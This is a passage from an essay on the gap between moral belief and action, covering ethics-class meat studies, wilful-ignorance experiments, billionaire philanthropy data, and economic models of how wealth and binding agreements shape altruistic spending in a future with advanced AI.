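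Students didn't know in advance which groups would discuss meat, but assignment was close to random only in the first of the two terms. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and all those who taught the ethics of meat were vegetarians. A separate test, in which each student got $10 to spend at a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, found no difference between the groups. In both, only 10% of those who spent the money bought something without meat. Two thirds of the students never used it, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. Nina Strohminger, a psychologist, told Scientific American that she wanted the result to be real but couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She also said that another nudge might reverse a change produced by one class.

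Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second study in 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). They had 730 students read and discuss Rachels, and most of the teaching assistants this time ate meat. About half of the students also watched an 11-minute film with graphic footage from factory farms. The comparison group was 226 students who were not enrolled in any of the courses. The researchers had hoped for purchase records from about 240 of the philosophy students but got them from only 113. They detected an effect, although a sample that small gave them little better than an even chance of detecting one as large as the first study's.

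| Students | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2017, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |

All of these figures are for purchases of at least $4.99. When the researchers included smaller purchases, meat's share in the 2019 class fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. The second fall was barely statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 60 students with receipts, so the difference between the two falls may be due to chance.

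This is good evidence that something in the classes changed what students bought, since the second study specified its main tests before the data came in. It is weaker evidence that the cause was a change in moral belief. In the 2017 study, the correlation between judging factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13, so students' opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what they bought. Even their stated plans to choose other food correlated with their purchases at only −0.22.

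Receipts are a crude measure, which partly explains the weak correlation. They covered only some restaurants, and a chocolate bar with crisps and mango slices counted as a purchase without meat. A student who thought eating meat was wrong could have looked like a meat eater because of two lunches. The class may also have changed what students ate in ways that had little to do with their beliefs. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American he suspected that social influence mattered most, because a vegetarian classmate or teacher makes giving up meat seem normal and achievable. His co-authors thought reasoning might have played a larger role.

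The film results also suggest that something besides belief affects what students buy. Students who saw the film changed their opinions no more than the others did. Afterwards, 51% of them called factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 56% of those who hadn't seen it. If the film did make students buy less meat, it did so without persuading any more of them that eating meat is wrong. Perhaps they already believed it, and now remembered an unpleasant image when choosing their food. Externalists and internalists could both accept this explanation.

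Near the end of each class, students could also pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. They pledged by drawing a doodle on a form after the teaching assistant had left the room. This was a very small commitment, yet of the 296 students who agreed that eating such meat is unethical and later said whether they had pledged, 111 (three in eight) had not. Some may have thought the pledge silly, or intended to avoid meat without promising to. Still, someone whose belief doesn't lead them to promise one day without factory-farmed meat is unlikely to give up much else because of it.

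Strangely, one class can change students' behaviour, while a career in ethics seems to change professors' behaviour very little. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors are set in their ways, and that if philosophy was ever going to change them, it did so when they were students. Schwitzgebel suggests that ethicists take their standard of conduct from their colleagues. A student who watches classmates argue against meat may come to think that her peers eat less of it than she had supposed, while an ethicist who publishes an argument against meat still has lunch with people who eat it.

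### Costlier beliefs and lasting effects

Other studies give little reason to expect much larger changes from classes or pamphlets. At Occidental College in California, the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante followed 215 students for an academic year. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat's share of the students' purchases fell from about 58% to 54% after a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, then slowly returned to roughly its starting level. The students may have been thinking as much of their own health as of anyone else, so the study is at best a partial test of moral motivation. The effect in the Riverside classes showed no sign of fading, but those researchers followed students for weeks or a few months, and the pandemic ended their plan to look for effects after a year.

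Few experiments have measured what people actually eat. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a study of animal-advocacy pamphlets at a college, counts only three earlier randomised trials that did so outside the laboratory. Two were the Occidental study and the first Riverside study, and the third changed which meal people got by default. Most other research on pamphlets relied on what people said they ate, and the ethics professors' emails show how inaccurate such reports can be.

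A student gives up almost nothing by buying a cheese sandwich instead of a chicken one. Giving away money is a bigger sacrifice, so the discussions of charity at Riverside offer a hint of how students respond to a more demanding conclusion. Singer counts $200 a month spent on restaurant meals as a luxury and asks readers to give such money away. Students who discussed his article were slightly less likely than those who discussed meat to say that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, with average answers of −0.33 and 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3.

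The students may have resented the argument. They may also have understood for the first time how much accepting it would require of them, and answered more honestly than students who had never thought about it. The researchers did not track these students' donations, so nobody knows whether any of them gave more. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed the earlier work on ethics teaching and practical conduct, including two economics studies with data on gifts to student charities. He found no sign of an overall effect on behaviour, but thought the research too limited to support any conclusion.

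If people reject a moral argument because acting on it would be expensive, there is no gap between their beliefs and their conduct. A survey about charity would record them as disagreeing with the argument, without showing that the expense was their reason. They would be hard to distinguish from people who honestly disagree, since many philosophers also reject Peter Singer's conclusion that affluent people ought to give much more to charity.

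### Choosing not to know

People can also accept a moral principle but avoid finding out when it applies to them. This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding available information because it would create pressure to act less selfishly. For example, someone who believes she shouldn't buy clothes made by children can keep buying cheap shirts without giving up that belief if she never asks who made them.

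Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang designed a game to test for what they called "moral wiggle room". One player chooses between option A, which always pays her $6, and option B, which always pays her $5. Each option also pays a stranger an amount that depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

| Her choice | She gets | Stranger gets, if interests conflict | Stranger gets, if interests agree |
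|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

A player chooses between two options, A and B, which determine how much money she and a stranger receive. If their interests conflict, she can give up $1 to get the stranger $4 more by choosing B. If their interests align, A is better for both of them. She doesn't know which version she is playing, but she can find out for free by pressing a button.

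If she presses it and then always does what is better for the stranger, the stranger gets $5 every time, and she gets $5 half the time and $6 the other half, an average of $5.50. If she doesn't press it and takes A, she gets $6 for certain and the stranger gets $3 on average. Staying ignorant therefore earns her an average of 50 cents more and costs the stranger an average of $2.

Ignorance also makes the selfish choice look innocent. Until the player presses the button, the stranger can expect $3 from either option, so the player seems to do no harm by taking the extra dollar. The harm lies in her failure to press, which is easy to overlook. Many players did not press the button, and players chose the equal split less often than when the experimenters told them what each option would pay.

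This doesn't prove that they were making excuses. A player might leave the button alone because she is in a hurry, or because she doesn't care about the stranger and so needs no excuse. Having to press a button first would also make a generous but inattentive player less likely to split the money equally. One could compare players who press the button with players who are given the same information by the experimenters. If failing to press were due to inattention unrelated to selfishness, the two groups should be about equally generous. If the players who press are more generous, then selfish players must be more likely to leave the button alone. That result still wouldn't show whether those selfish players were protecting their self-image or were uninterested. Only the players protecting their self-image have a moral motive, and a reminder would be most likely to change their behavior.

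The film in the Riverside classes raises the same problem in a more natural setting. In 2017 the researchers sent students a link to it and warned them that some of the footage might upset them. A third of the students in the meat groups said they had watched it all, a quarter had watched part of it, and 42% hadn't watched any. But many students will skip anything optional, and those in the charity groups, who got a longer film about hunger with a similar warning, were even less likely to watch it. So the figures for the meat groups don't show that students were shielding themselves from the facts about their food.

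In 2019 teaching assistants showed the film at the start of class and told students that they could leave the room while it played. Only one of more than 350 students left, though the researchers later learned that some others had closed their eyes for part of it. Most of the avoidance disappeared when avoiding the film took more effort than watching it, which suggests that much of the avoidance had been laziness. Closing one's eyes looks more like a wish not to know, though it could equally be squeamishness. Some of those who stayed may also have wanted to leave but been embarrassed to walk out in front of their classmates.

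In 2017, 54% of the students who watched the whole film at home called factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 38% of those who watched none of it. This gap probably arose because students who already disapproved of factory farming were more willing to watch. In 2019, when almost everyone in the film groups saw the film, their opinions were no different from those of students who hadn't seen it. There is some evidence in the receipts that the film does more than the article to change what people buy. If it does, then when watching was optional, the film mainly reached students who already agreed with it.

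People may therefore protect their habits by avoiding vivid reminders of a belief as well as the belief itself. This makes wilful ignorance harder to overcome by argument, since someone who fully accepts that factory farming is wrong can still avoid reminders of it.

### Weak beliefs, weak pressure and small effects

Someone optimistic about moral agreement can reply that the beliefs in these studies were weak. The 43% of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical include those who agreed only slightly. Ethicists gave regularly eating mammals an average rating of 4.0 on a scale where 3 means somewhat bad and 5 means neutral. A person who holds that view can eat a steak without any weakness of will if he thinks the pleasure outweighs the small wrong. He is more like Ben, who weighed morality against his holiday and chose the holiday, than like Carla, who chose the holiday against her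 own judgment. A whole society might hold its moral beliefs much more firmly after long reflection.

The reply is fair, and it limits what anyone can infer from the small correlations. It is less convincing for charitable giving. Ethicists named a share of income that the typical professor should give, and gave noticeably less. Some may have had reason to think they weren't typical, but it is unlikely that most did.

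The studies also put people under very little social pressure. Students did not know that anyone would check what they bought for lunch, and they understood that their teachers would not see their questionnaire answers. Classmates could see each other's choices only during the pledge, and the results varied widely between classes. In one class, 1 of 19 students pledged, and in another, 11 of 14 did. One teaching assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students also pledged more often when their teaching assistant had said that he or she was vegetarian (31%) than when the assistant had said the opposite (20%). Whether the class had seen the film made no detectable difference.

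These differences suggest that a moral belief can have much more effect when other people are visibly acting on it, and that the belief only partly explains why people act. In a class where nobody stood up, most students did not act, even though they had read the same article and heard similar arguments.

A small average effect can matter a great deal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. A single 50-minute class at Riverside cut meat's share of campus purchases by about an eighth, in relative terms, at almost no expense. The receipts don't cover meals cooked at home, so students may have eaten some of that meat elsewhere. But even if only a quarter of the effect were real and lasted, few other 50-minute activities would do as much for animals.

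Small effects are much less useful if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a mostly-great future is a narrow target. A population that moved an eighth of the way towards what it believed was right would do a lot of good by today's standards but still fall far short of such a future.

### People with far more money and better advice

None of these studies included anyone very rich or powerful. The professors decided what to do with a few per cent of a salary, and the students with a few dollars. Their choices don't show what someone would do with a fortune so large that she could give most of it away without changing her life. She would feel the loss less, but she would be giving up much more power. Averages across hundreds of people are also a poor guide to a future in which a handful of people make the important decisions. In the American survey, 27% of ethicists reported eating no meat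 from mammals. If a few of those surveyed held the power, whether they belonged to that minority would matter far more than how much meat the whole group ate on average.

Better advice might also have effects that a class cannot. A teaching assistant has 50 minutes and 20 students, while an AI adviser could answer every objection one person had, for as long as she was willing to listen. It could also remind her of her own conclusions when she had to choose, as the film may have done. But it could just as easily help her avoid what she would rather not hear. The player in the wiggle-room game could avoid the information only by choosing not to press the button. A rich person can employ others to find things out and tell her only what she has asked to hear, so she need not even know that there was more to learn.

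Ethics professors are perhaps the closest we have to well-advised people, since they can follow the best arguments and know the replies to them. Their ordinary behaviour is discouraging, but it is a poor guide to how people would behave in a society that had come to agree. The American ethicists who thought eating mammals was wrong worked in universities where most people outside philosophy saw nothing wrong with it. If Schwitzgebel is right that they based their standard of conduct on the people around them, they might have behaved quite differently among colleagues who shared their view.

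If people copy what their neighbours believe, universal agreement about what is right would strengthen each person's motive to do it. But if they copy what their neighbours do, everyone in a country where nobody gives could sincerely agree that they should give, see that nobody else does, and keep giving nothing.

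## Self-interest in a very rich society

For a citizen who earns £30,000 a year, giving away £3,000 may mean going without a holiday. If she earned £30 million, she would hardly notice the £3,000. Citizens of a country that became much richer might therefore start to give even if their moral motives stayed as weak as before and nobody saw a neighbour give first.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* sets out the general argument. Most people have both selfish wants and moral aims, and the selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing, but the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. So as people get richer, each extra dollar does less for their selfish wants but about as much as before for their moral aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future decision-makers to be vastly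 rich, and at that level of wealth even someone who cared only slightly about doing good might spend almost all her money on it.

In an older essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, predicting that the future would be much more altruistic than the present. He describes two ways things could turn out well. In one, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good. Christiano puts more weight on the second, because he thinks patient people will gain influence over time and that long-term values are mostly altruistic. The argument from diminishing returns instead implies that each person will spend more altruistically as she gets richer,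 so it doesn't require altruists to gain anything at others' expense.

### Three ways to divide a fortune

Suppose a woman divides her wealth between x dollars for herself and g dollars for a moral aim. In the model most favourable to the optimist, her satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + kg

where k is one millionth per dollar. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/x, which shrinks as she spends more, while an extra dollar given away always adds k. She therefore spends on herself until 1/x has fallen to k, which happens at $1 million, and gives away everything above that. If she has $100,000 she gives nothing, and if she has $1 billion she gives 99.9%. A weaker motive only raises the threshold. If she cared a thousand times less, she would keep $1 billion, but she would still give away 99.9% of a trillion.

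Now add a selfish good, s, that she never tires of and values at twice k per dollar:

U = ln(x) + 2ks + kg

She spends $500,000 on her ordinary wants and every further dollar on s, because it always adds twice as much satisfaction as a gift would. She gives nothing, however rich she is, although she cares about her moral aim as much as before. If she valued s at half of k, she would never buy any of it. When two wants are both linear, all the remaining money goes to the one that yields more satisfaction per dollar, however small its advantage. Prices therefore matter as much as motives. If doing good cost a third as much, k would triple, and she would give away everything above about $333,000.

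In the third model, her moral aim has diminishing returns too:

U = 0.95 ln(x) + 0.05 ln(g)

She divides her money so that an extra dollar adds the same amount to her utility whether she keeps it or gives it away, which means 0.95/x = 0.05/g, where x is what she keeps and g is what she gives. She therefore gives 5% whether she has $100,000 or $1 billion. Someone might behave like this if she gives to feel that she has done her share, since what seems a fair share grows with her means.

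| Her wealth | Gives, if only the moral aim is linear | Gives, if a selfish good is linear and stronger | Gives, if both have the same diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| $10 million | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% | 5% |

The optimist doesn't need the value of moral aims to grow in exact proportion to the money given. If it grew with the square root of that money, a woman who gave away 5% when she had $100,000 would give away about 96% if she had $1 billion. But the returns to her moral aims must diminish more slowly than the returns to every one of her selfish wants.

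### What billionaires give

How much the very rich give away is a rough test of these models. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. They estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

Nobody had counted billionaires' gifts directly. Altrata, a company that sells data about wealthy people, reported in *Ultra High Net Worth Philanthropy 2024* that people worth at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought assumed that they also gave about a quarter of the $190 billion. Altrata's own figures imply a little less, about $40 billion, because the $190 billion was almost 38% of all giving by individuals and billionaires' gifts were 8%.

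The estimate still fits newer data fairly well. *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban 2026) counts 3,795 billionaires with a combined $15.1 trillion in 2025. Altrata puts yearly giving by everyone worth at least $30 million at $207 billion. If billionaires still account for between a fifth and a quarter of that, they give about $41 to $52 billion a year, or roughly 5.5 to 7% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forbes put billionaire wealth at $20.1 trillion in March 2026, which would lower the share to 4 or 5%. Actual returns have also been much higher than 5%. Billionaires' combined wealth rose by $1.7 trillion in 2025, partly because there were more of them, and $50 billion is about 3% of that increase.

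Even these figures may overstate how much billionaires give. Fortune (2025) reports that they gave or pledged around $185 billion over a decade, or less than $20 billion a year, though unannounced gifts may explain some of the difference.

To distinguish the models, we need to know how giving changes with wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that richer people hardly give a larger share than others, and may even give a smaller one within rich countries, but they cite no study for this. Altrata's figures allow a rough check among the very rich. Billionaires gave about 21% of the money donated by people worth at least $30 million, but owned 23 to 25% of that group's wealth, so they gave a slightly smaller share of their fortunes than the rest of the group. Among far less wealthy people, the American ethics professors who gave anything typically gave 3.7% of their income. A salary isn't directly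 comparable to an assumed return on a fortune, but a share that stays at a few per cent across such a wide range of wealth looks much more like the third model than the first.

The first model also predicts implausibly large gifts from the rich. If a woman with $100,000 gives away 3%, the model implies that she values a dollar given away as much as the last of the $97,000 she keeps. She would then keep only $97,000 however rich she became. With $1 million, she would give away 90%, and very few people give anything like that much.

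A defender of the first model can reply that billionaires reinvest most of their income and may give it away later. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50% of what billionaires spend. People worth at least $30 million together donate $207 billion a year and spend $290 billion on luxury goods. By these measures, the rich are much more generous than the 6% figure suggests, but the measures leave out savings, which might never reach anyone else.

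Lifetime totals avoid some of this problem. Forbes found in 2025 that the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lives, or 4.6% of their wealth with the gifts added back in, down from 5% a year earlier. Forbes counts money that has reached charities and leaves out money still in a donor's foundation. Later Forbes figures, reproduced in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026), show that Elon Musk had given 0.06%, Larry Page 0.03% and Jeff Bezos 1.85%. Warren Buffett, at 32%, was the only one of the 11 richest above 5%. Even the country's 25 leading philanthropists had given only 14%, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*.

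Sudden gains in wealth also don't lead to a matching rise in gifts. Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026) report that the 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, an inflation-adjusted increase of 35%, or about $6 billion, over the year before. Around the same time, the Forbes 400 had become $1.2 trillion richer in a year. In the first model, people who were already giving would give away all of such a gain.

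These lists are biased against the first model, however, because they leave out anyone who has given away enough to stop being a billionaire. The woman who keeps $1 million would not appear on them. People who build huge companies may also care less about giving than other people would with the same money. MacKenzie Scott, who received her Amazon shares in her divorce from Bezos, has given away about $26 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that she still has nearly $37 billion because the shares have risen so much.

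Some rich people may also hold back because they doubt that their gifts would help. *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard'* (Fore, 2026) quotes Musk saying it is very difficult to give money away "for the reality of goodness". Liz Baker, who runs a charity, agrees that it is hard. If Musk expects a further gift to do almost no good, he could care a great deal about doing good and still give little. But Scott has managed to give billions, partly through large gifts that recipients can spend as they see fit. Musk says her giving makes the world worse off. The two may differ in their beliefs about charity or their values, not just in how strongly they want to do good.

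The evidence therefore favours the third model for the wealth people have now, but it can't show what they would do with far more. Suppose we add a very weak linear concern to that model, worth one trillionth per dollar. At $100 billion, the woman would give 5.5%, and nobody could tell her apart from someone without that concern. At $1,000 trillion, what a millionaire would have after becoming a billion times richer, she would give 99.9%. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the argument gives some reason to expect a larger altruistic share in future, but not strong reason to expect that most spending will be altruistic.

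### Wants without limit

The optimist's claim about selfish wants fits ordinary luxuries well. Imberg and Shaban report that 15% of billionaires have a private jet and about 5% have a luxury yacht. The average billionaire has $4 billion and could afford many jets, but evidently doesn't want many. Most of the money stays invested, largely in companies. So some selfish wants do run out, but the money left over won't necessarily go to moral aims. Some billionaires may want control of a company, or wealth itself, and such wants may have no natural limit.

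MacAskill and Moorhouse list several other wants that more resources would never satisfy. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. They might collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, or build ever more shrines to themselves while knowing that the shrines help nobody. Few people show signs of such wants today, but some of these goods, such as copies of oneself, can't be bought yet. Advanced technology could create selfish goods that play the same role for the very rich as s does in the second model.

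Some of these wants are worse for the world than others. A man who fills a galaxy with blissful copies of himself creates an enormous number of happy lives, and a utilitarian might approve. But if the best experiences are ones he would never think of having, most of his galaxy's potential value could still be lost. A galaxy full of shrines would be worth almost nothing on most moral views.

Status is different because it depends on what other people have, so making everyone richer doesn't let more people come first. If two rivals each want the larger galactic art installation and both double their budgets, neither gains anything and both still want to get ahead. Imberg and Shaban count 201 billionaires who own a direct stake in a sports team. If there are only a few famous teams, richer bidders will mostly push up the price.

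Competition for status can benefit others. If people admired generosity more than yachts, rivals might compete to give the most, and a rich society could give a great deal. But the donors would have reason to choose whatever causes impressed their audience. Funding a cause too strange for most people to understand would win them little admiration, even if it was the right one. Musk makes a similar complaint when he says it is easy to give money away for the appearance of goodness.

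The most serious rivals to a correct moral motive may be mistaken moral motives. Someone who wants as many people as possible to worship his god, or as much land as possible to remain wilderness, can use any amount of money. He isn't selfish, and he may give away almost everything he has. According to the argument from diminishing returns, wealth will greatly increase his spending on his cause, just as it does for someone who wants to do whatever is right. The same applies to every want whose returns diminish slowly, whether or not it is good.

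Altruists may still be unusually common among people with roughly linear preferences, who value extra resources about as much however rich they already are. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, about ten in N of the people in this group will have them. If N were 1,000, altruists would be only 1% of the group.

### Whether patient altruists will come to own more

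Altruists could gain influence if they save while other people spend. Christiano argues that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need resources, so both will try to acquire and defend them. The altruist will do this before she starts making people happy, because otherwise her rival could take over everything. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, because people who care about the distant future invest what others consume. They may also have more children or try to shape governments a century ahead.

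A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose altruists own 1% of all wealth, everyone earns 5% a year, and altruists spend 1% of their wealth each year while others spend 4%. The altruists' wealth then grows by about 4% a year and everyone else's by about 1%. The altruists would own half of all wealth after 157 years and 99% after 314.

But after 20 years they own only 1.8%. If people permanently settle the most important questions soon after advanced AI arrives, patience will not have had time to matter.

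The calculation also assumes that everyone earns the same return, but a few people can gain far more from a boom than others gain from saving carefully. The number of people with more than $50 billion grew from 10 in 2017 to 29 in 2025, and their share of all billionaire wealth rose from 7% to 27%. Imberg and Shaban attribute much of this to technology companies and the AI boom. An altruist who saved patiently but held the wrong stocks would have fallen behind.

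She would also need successors who shared her aims. Christiano thinks the difficulty of passing on values is one reason patient altruists haven't fared better historically. Children form their own values, and a growing foundation has to hire people whose ordinary views gradually change what it does. Imberg and Shaban expect billionaires to pass on $6.6 trillion over the next decade, much of it to spouses and adult children. Fore reports that younger donors tend to prefer causes such as climate change and racial justice, while older ones focus on health and education, so the successors of a patient donor who cares about malaria may spend her money on something else.

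Christiano suggests that machine intelligence could remove this obstacle by letting people choose the values of the systems that succeed them. A reader objected that people would have to build systems that kept their values, and give those systems altruistic values, before evolution went much further. Christiano agreed that values could change in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would cope above 50% but below 90%.

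The biggest assumption is that patient people are altruists. Christiano observes that most selfish preferences today concern the near future, so people who care what happens in a thousand years mostly have other reasons. He admits that he bases this impression largely on academics and intellectuals. The pattern could also change, because a person who expected to live for a million years would have selfish reasons to be patient, as would someone who wanted his copies to outlast the stars. Religious or political fanatics can be patient too.

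Even a sincere altruist has to stop saving at some point. Until she does, she looks much like someone who simply enjoys being rich, and today's low rates of giving are consistent with either motive. Selection for saving most favors people who never spend anything, and who therefore do no good with their money.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

A great future might not require anyone to aim at it. For most of history, people tried to enrich themselves and their families, and hardly anyone tried to enrich the world. Humanity still became far richer, because both sides of a trade can gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people pursuing their own good with the help of advanced AI might produce a mostly-great future in the same way.

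This could happen if what is good overall is the sum of what is good for each individual, and if everyone who looked for a good life found the same, best kind of life. The second condition would be more plausible if people could perceive the goodness of an experience directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nobody should be confident of either condition. The first could fail because beauty or wild nature might matter even if they benefit no one. People may also fail to pursue their own good. For example, even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, most people would refuse to become machines for producing it.

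Someone who wants a good life for herself has no selfish reason to create a billion other good lives, even though on some moral views that would be the most valuable thing she could do. Christiano thinks this could make the future much worse, since he regards large happy populations as a huge source of value. He also worries that the future might be filled with minds that crave survival but feel no joy, or that most resources might go to machines that experience nothing. The inhabitants would have no selfish reason in either case to replace themselves with happier beings.

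For these reasons, Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. That would be true if they did more than 99 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else. But the future still wouldn't be mostly-great, because if value grows in proportion to resources and the other 99% of resources produce little, the world would achieve only a small percentage of the value it could have. Christiano's claim is therefore compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that most of the possible value would be missing.

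The comparison with trade also depends on people being able to refuse a deal. A baker has to pay his miller because otherwise the miller will sell his flour to someone else. Chickens cannot protest or hold out for better terms, and neither can digital minds that people design to enjoy serving them. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Trade made people richer throughout that period and made it easier for them to buy meat.

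Human beings could also lose the protection of having something to trade. Most people have it today because others want their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human labour to lose its economic value after advanced AI arrives, and anyone who owned nothing at that point would have little to offer in exchange for a share of the wealth. They would depend on the generosity of those who had it, or on laws that entitled them to a share.

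*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* is more hopeful about those who cannot bargain. It argues that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering mainly when that saves them effort. As technology improves, the most efficient way of doing things will probably involve less suffering, and avoiding what remains will take less effort. The paper treats farmed animals as the obvious difficulty, since Americans kill about ten billion land animals a year for food. But if meat grown without animals became cheaper and tasted as good, people who now care too little to change their diet might change it anyway.

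This argument relies on moral action becoming cheaper, whereas the argument from diminishing returns relies on people becoming richer. It may work better for people whose moral motives are very weak. A citizen who would give up £30 for the poor, but not £3,000, could do her whole duty if the cost of helping fell a hundredfold. But the argument works only where the kind option is the cheap one. If the cheapest workers were digital minds that suffered, people would have to give something up to spare them, and laziness would make them less likely to do so.

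## Agreements that make up for weak moral motives

A law can make helping cheaper for each citizen even when the help itself costs the same. In the country of non-givers, a woman who wouldn't give £3,000 by herself may still vote for a law that takes £3,000 from every adult. Her gift alone would send the poor £3,000. If the country has 10 million adults, the law costs her the same amount but sends the poor £30 billion, which she can think worth the money even if she cares very little about poverty.

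Street lighting is a public good because everyone on the street benefits from it, whoever paid. Poverty relief is similar for people who want it on moral grounds. If the woman's neighbours end poverty, she gets the world she wanted and keeps her money, so she is tempted to free-ride by leaving others to pay. Something is a moral public good if many people want it for moral reasons and nobody can stop any of them from benefiting once it exists. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor credit the economist Milton Friedman with noticing the problem first.

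### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income. If a peasant's income counts as 1, a noble judges the state of the kingdom by

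U = ln(x) + ln(p)

where x is his own income and p is the income of each peasant. The second term is the peasants' average welfare, so each peasant counts for one millionth of it.

Suppose a noble considers giving one unit of income to one peasant. The noble would lose 1/x, or 1/10,000, in welfare, and the peasant would gain about 1. But the noble gives the peasant's gain a weight of only one millionth, so it matters to him a hundredth as much as his own loss. He therefore keeps his money, although the peasant would have gained about 10,000 times as much welfare as the noble would have lost.

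Now suppose the king takes one unit from every noble. Each noble still loses 1/10,000, but the peasants receive a thousand units, which are worth 1,000/1,000,000, or 1/1,000, to each noble. The tax is therefore worth ten times what he loses, so all thousand nobles can consistently refuse to give voluntarily and vote for the tax.

At a tax rate t, a noble keeps 10,000(1 − t) and each peasant has 1 + 10t. The noble's U is highest when t is 45%, which leaves the nobles as a group and the peasants as a group with 5.5 million units each. He values this as much as he would value tripling his own income while the peasants stayed poor. Christiano writes of a 90% tax, but that is roughly the highest rate a noble would accept over no tax at all, since it leaves him with 1,000 and each peasant with 10, which he values no more than the untaxed outcome. *Moral public goods example*, by IssaRice, sets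 out to calculate this highest acceptable rate.

David Friedman argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* that if almost everyone wants the hungry fed, someone will feed them without help from politicians. Christiano rejects this, using the example of an imagined kingdom where everyone with money wants the peasants to have more but nobody gives them anything.

His result holds for a wide range of assumptions about how much the nobles care. A noble who cared more than a hundred times as much as in his example would give without a law, and one who cared less than a tenth as much would oppose even a small tax. The range between those two points is a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. In a country with 100 million equally rich taxpayers, it would be a factor of 100 million, so the result would depend much less on the exact numbers chosen.

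Some real taxpayers don't care about the poor at all and would only lose from the tax, so it is rarely true that everyone prefers it. It is also unclear whether people vote as the model predicts. Lopez-Cantor, an economist at Aix-Marseille University, observes that researchers know much less about how people's motives for giving affect their views on taxation than about what determines giving.

### Ten billion people who care very little

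Forethought applies the same reasoning to a very rich future. In its model, people spend money on three things. Basics are food, shelter and other ordinary comforts, and an extra dollar of them matters less the more a person has. Self-sims are simulated copies of a person, which only that person values. Consensium stands for whatever everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. A person's satisfaction is

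u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is her spending on basics, y is her spending on self-sims, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. She values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

Suppose one ruler owns the entire $100 trillion. When she has spent x dollars on basics, an extra dollar of them adds 1/(2√x) to her satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 at $400. Beyond that point she gets more from self-sims, which are copies of herself, because each dollar of them always adds 0.025. She spends the rest of her money on self-sims and nothing on consensium.

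If 10 billion people own equal shares, each has $10,000. Without an agreement, each makes the ruler's choice with less money, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

But if they can bind themselves to act together, one dollar from everyone gives consensium $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each of them. That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so nobody wants self-sims. The value of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05 at $100, so everyone spends $100 on basics and puts the other $9,900 into consensium.

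| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, binding agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505, though none of them has become any less selfish.

Such an agreement works only if enough people take part. With N people, a dollar from each is worth N × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each person, which exceeds 0.025 only if N is more than 5 billion. Four billion people with these preferences would sign no such agreement and buy self-sims, while six billion would spend almost everything on consensium. The switch is abrupt because people value both goods linearly.

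### How much the strength of the motive matters

Forethought concludes that what people's shared aims are may matter more than how much people care about them. A very selfish population and a very altruistic one would spend their money in much the same way if everyone cared at least a little and could make a binding agreement to pay.

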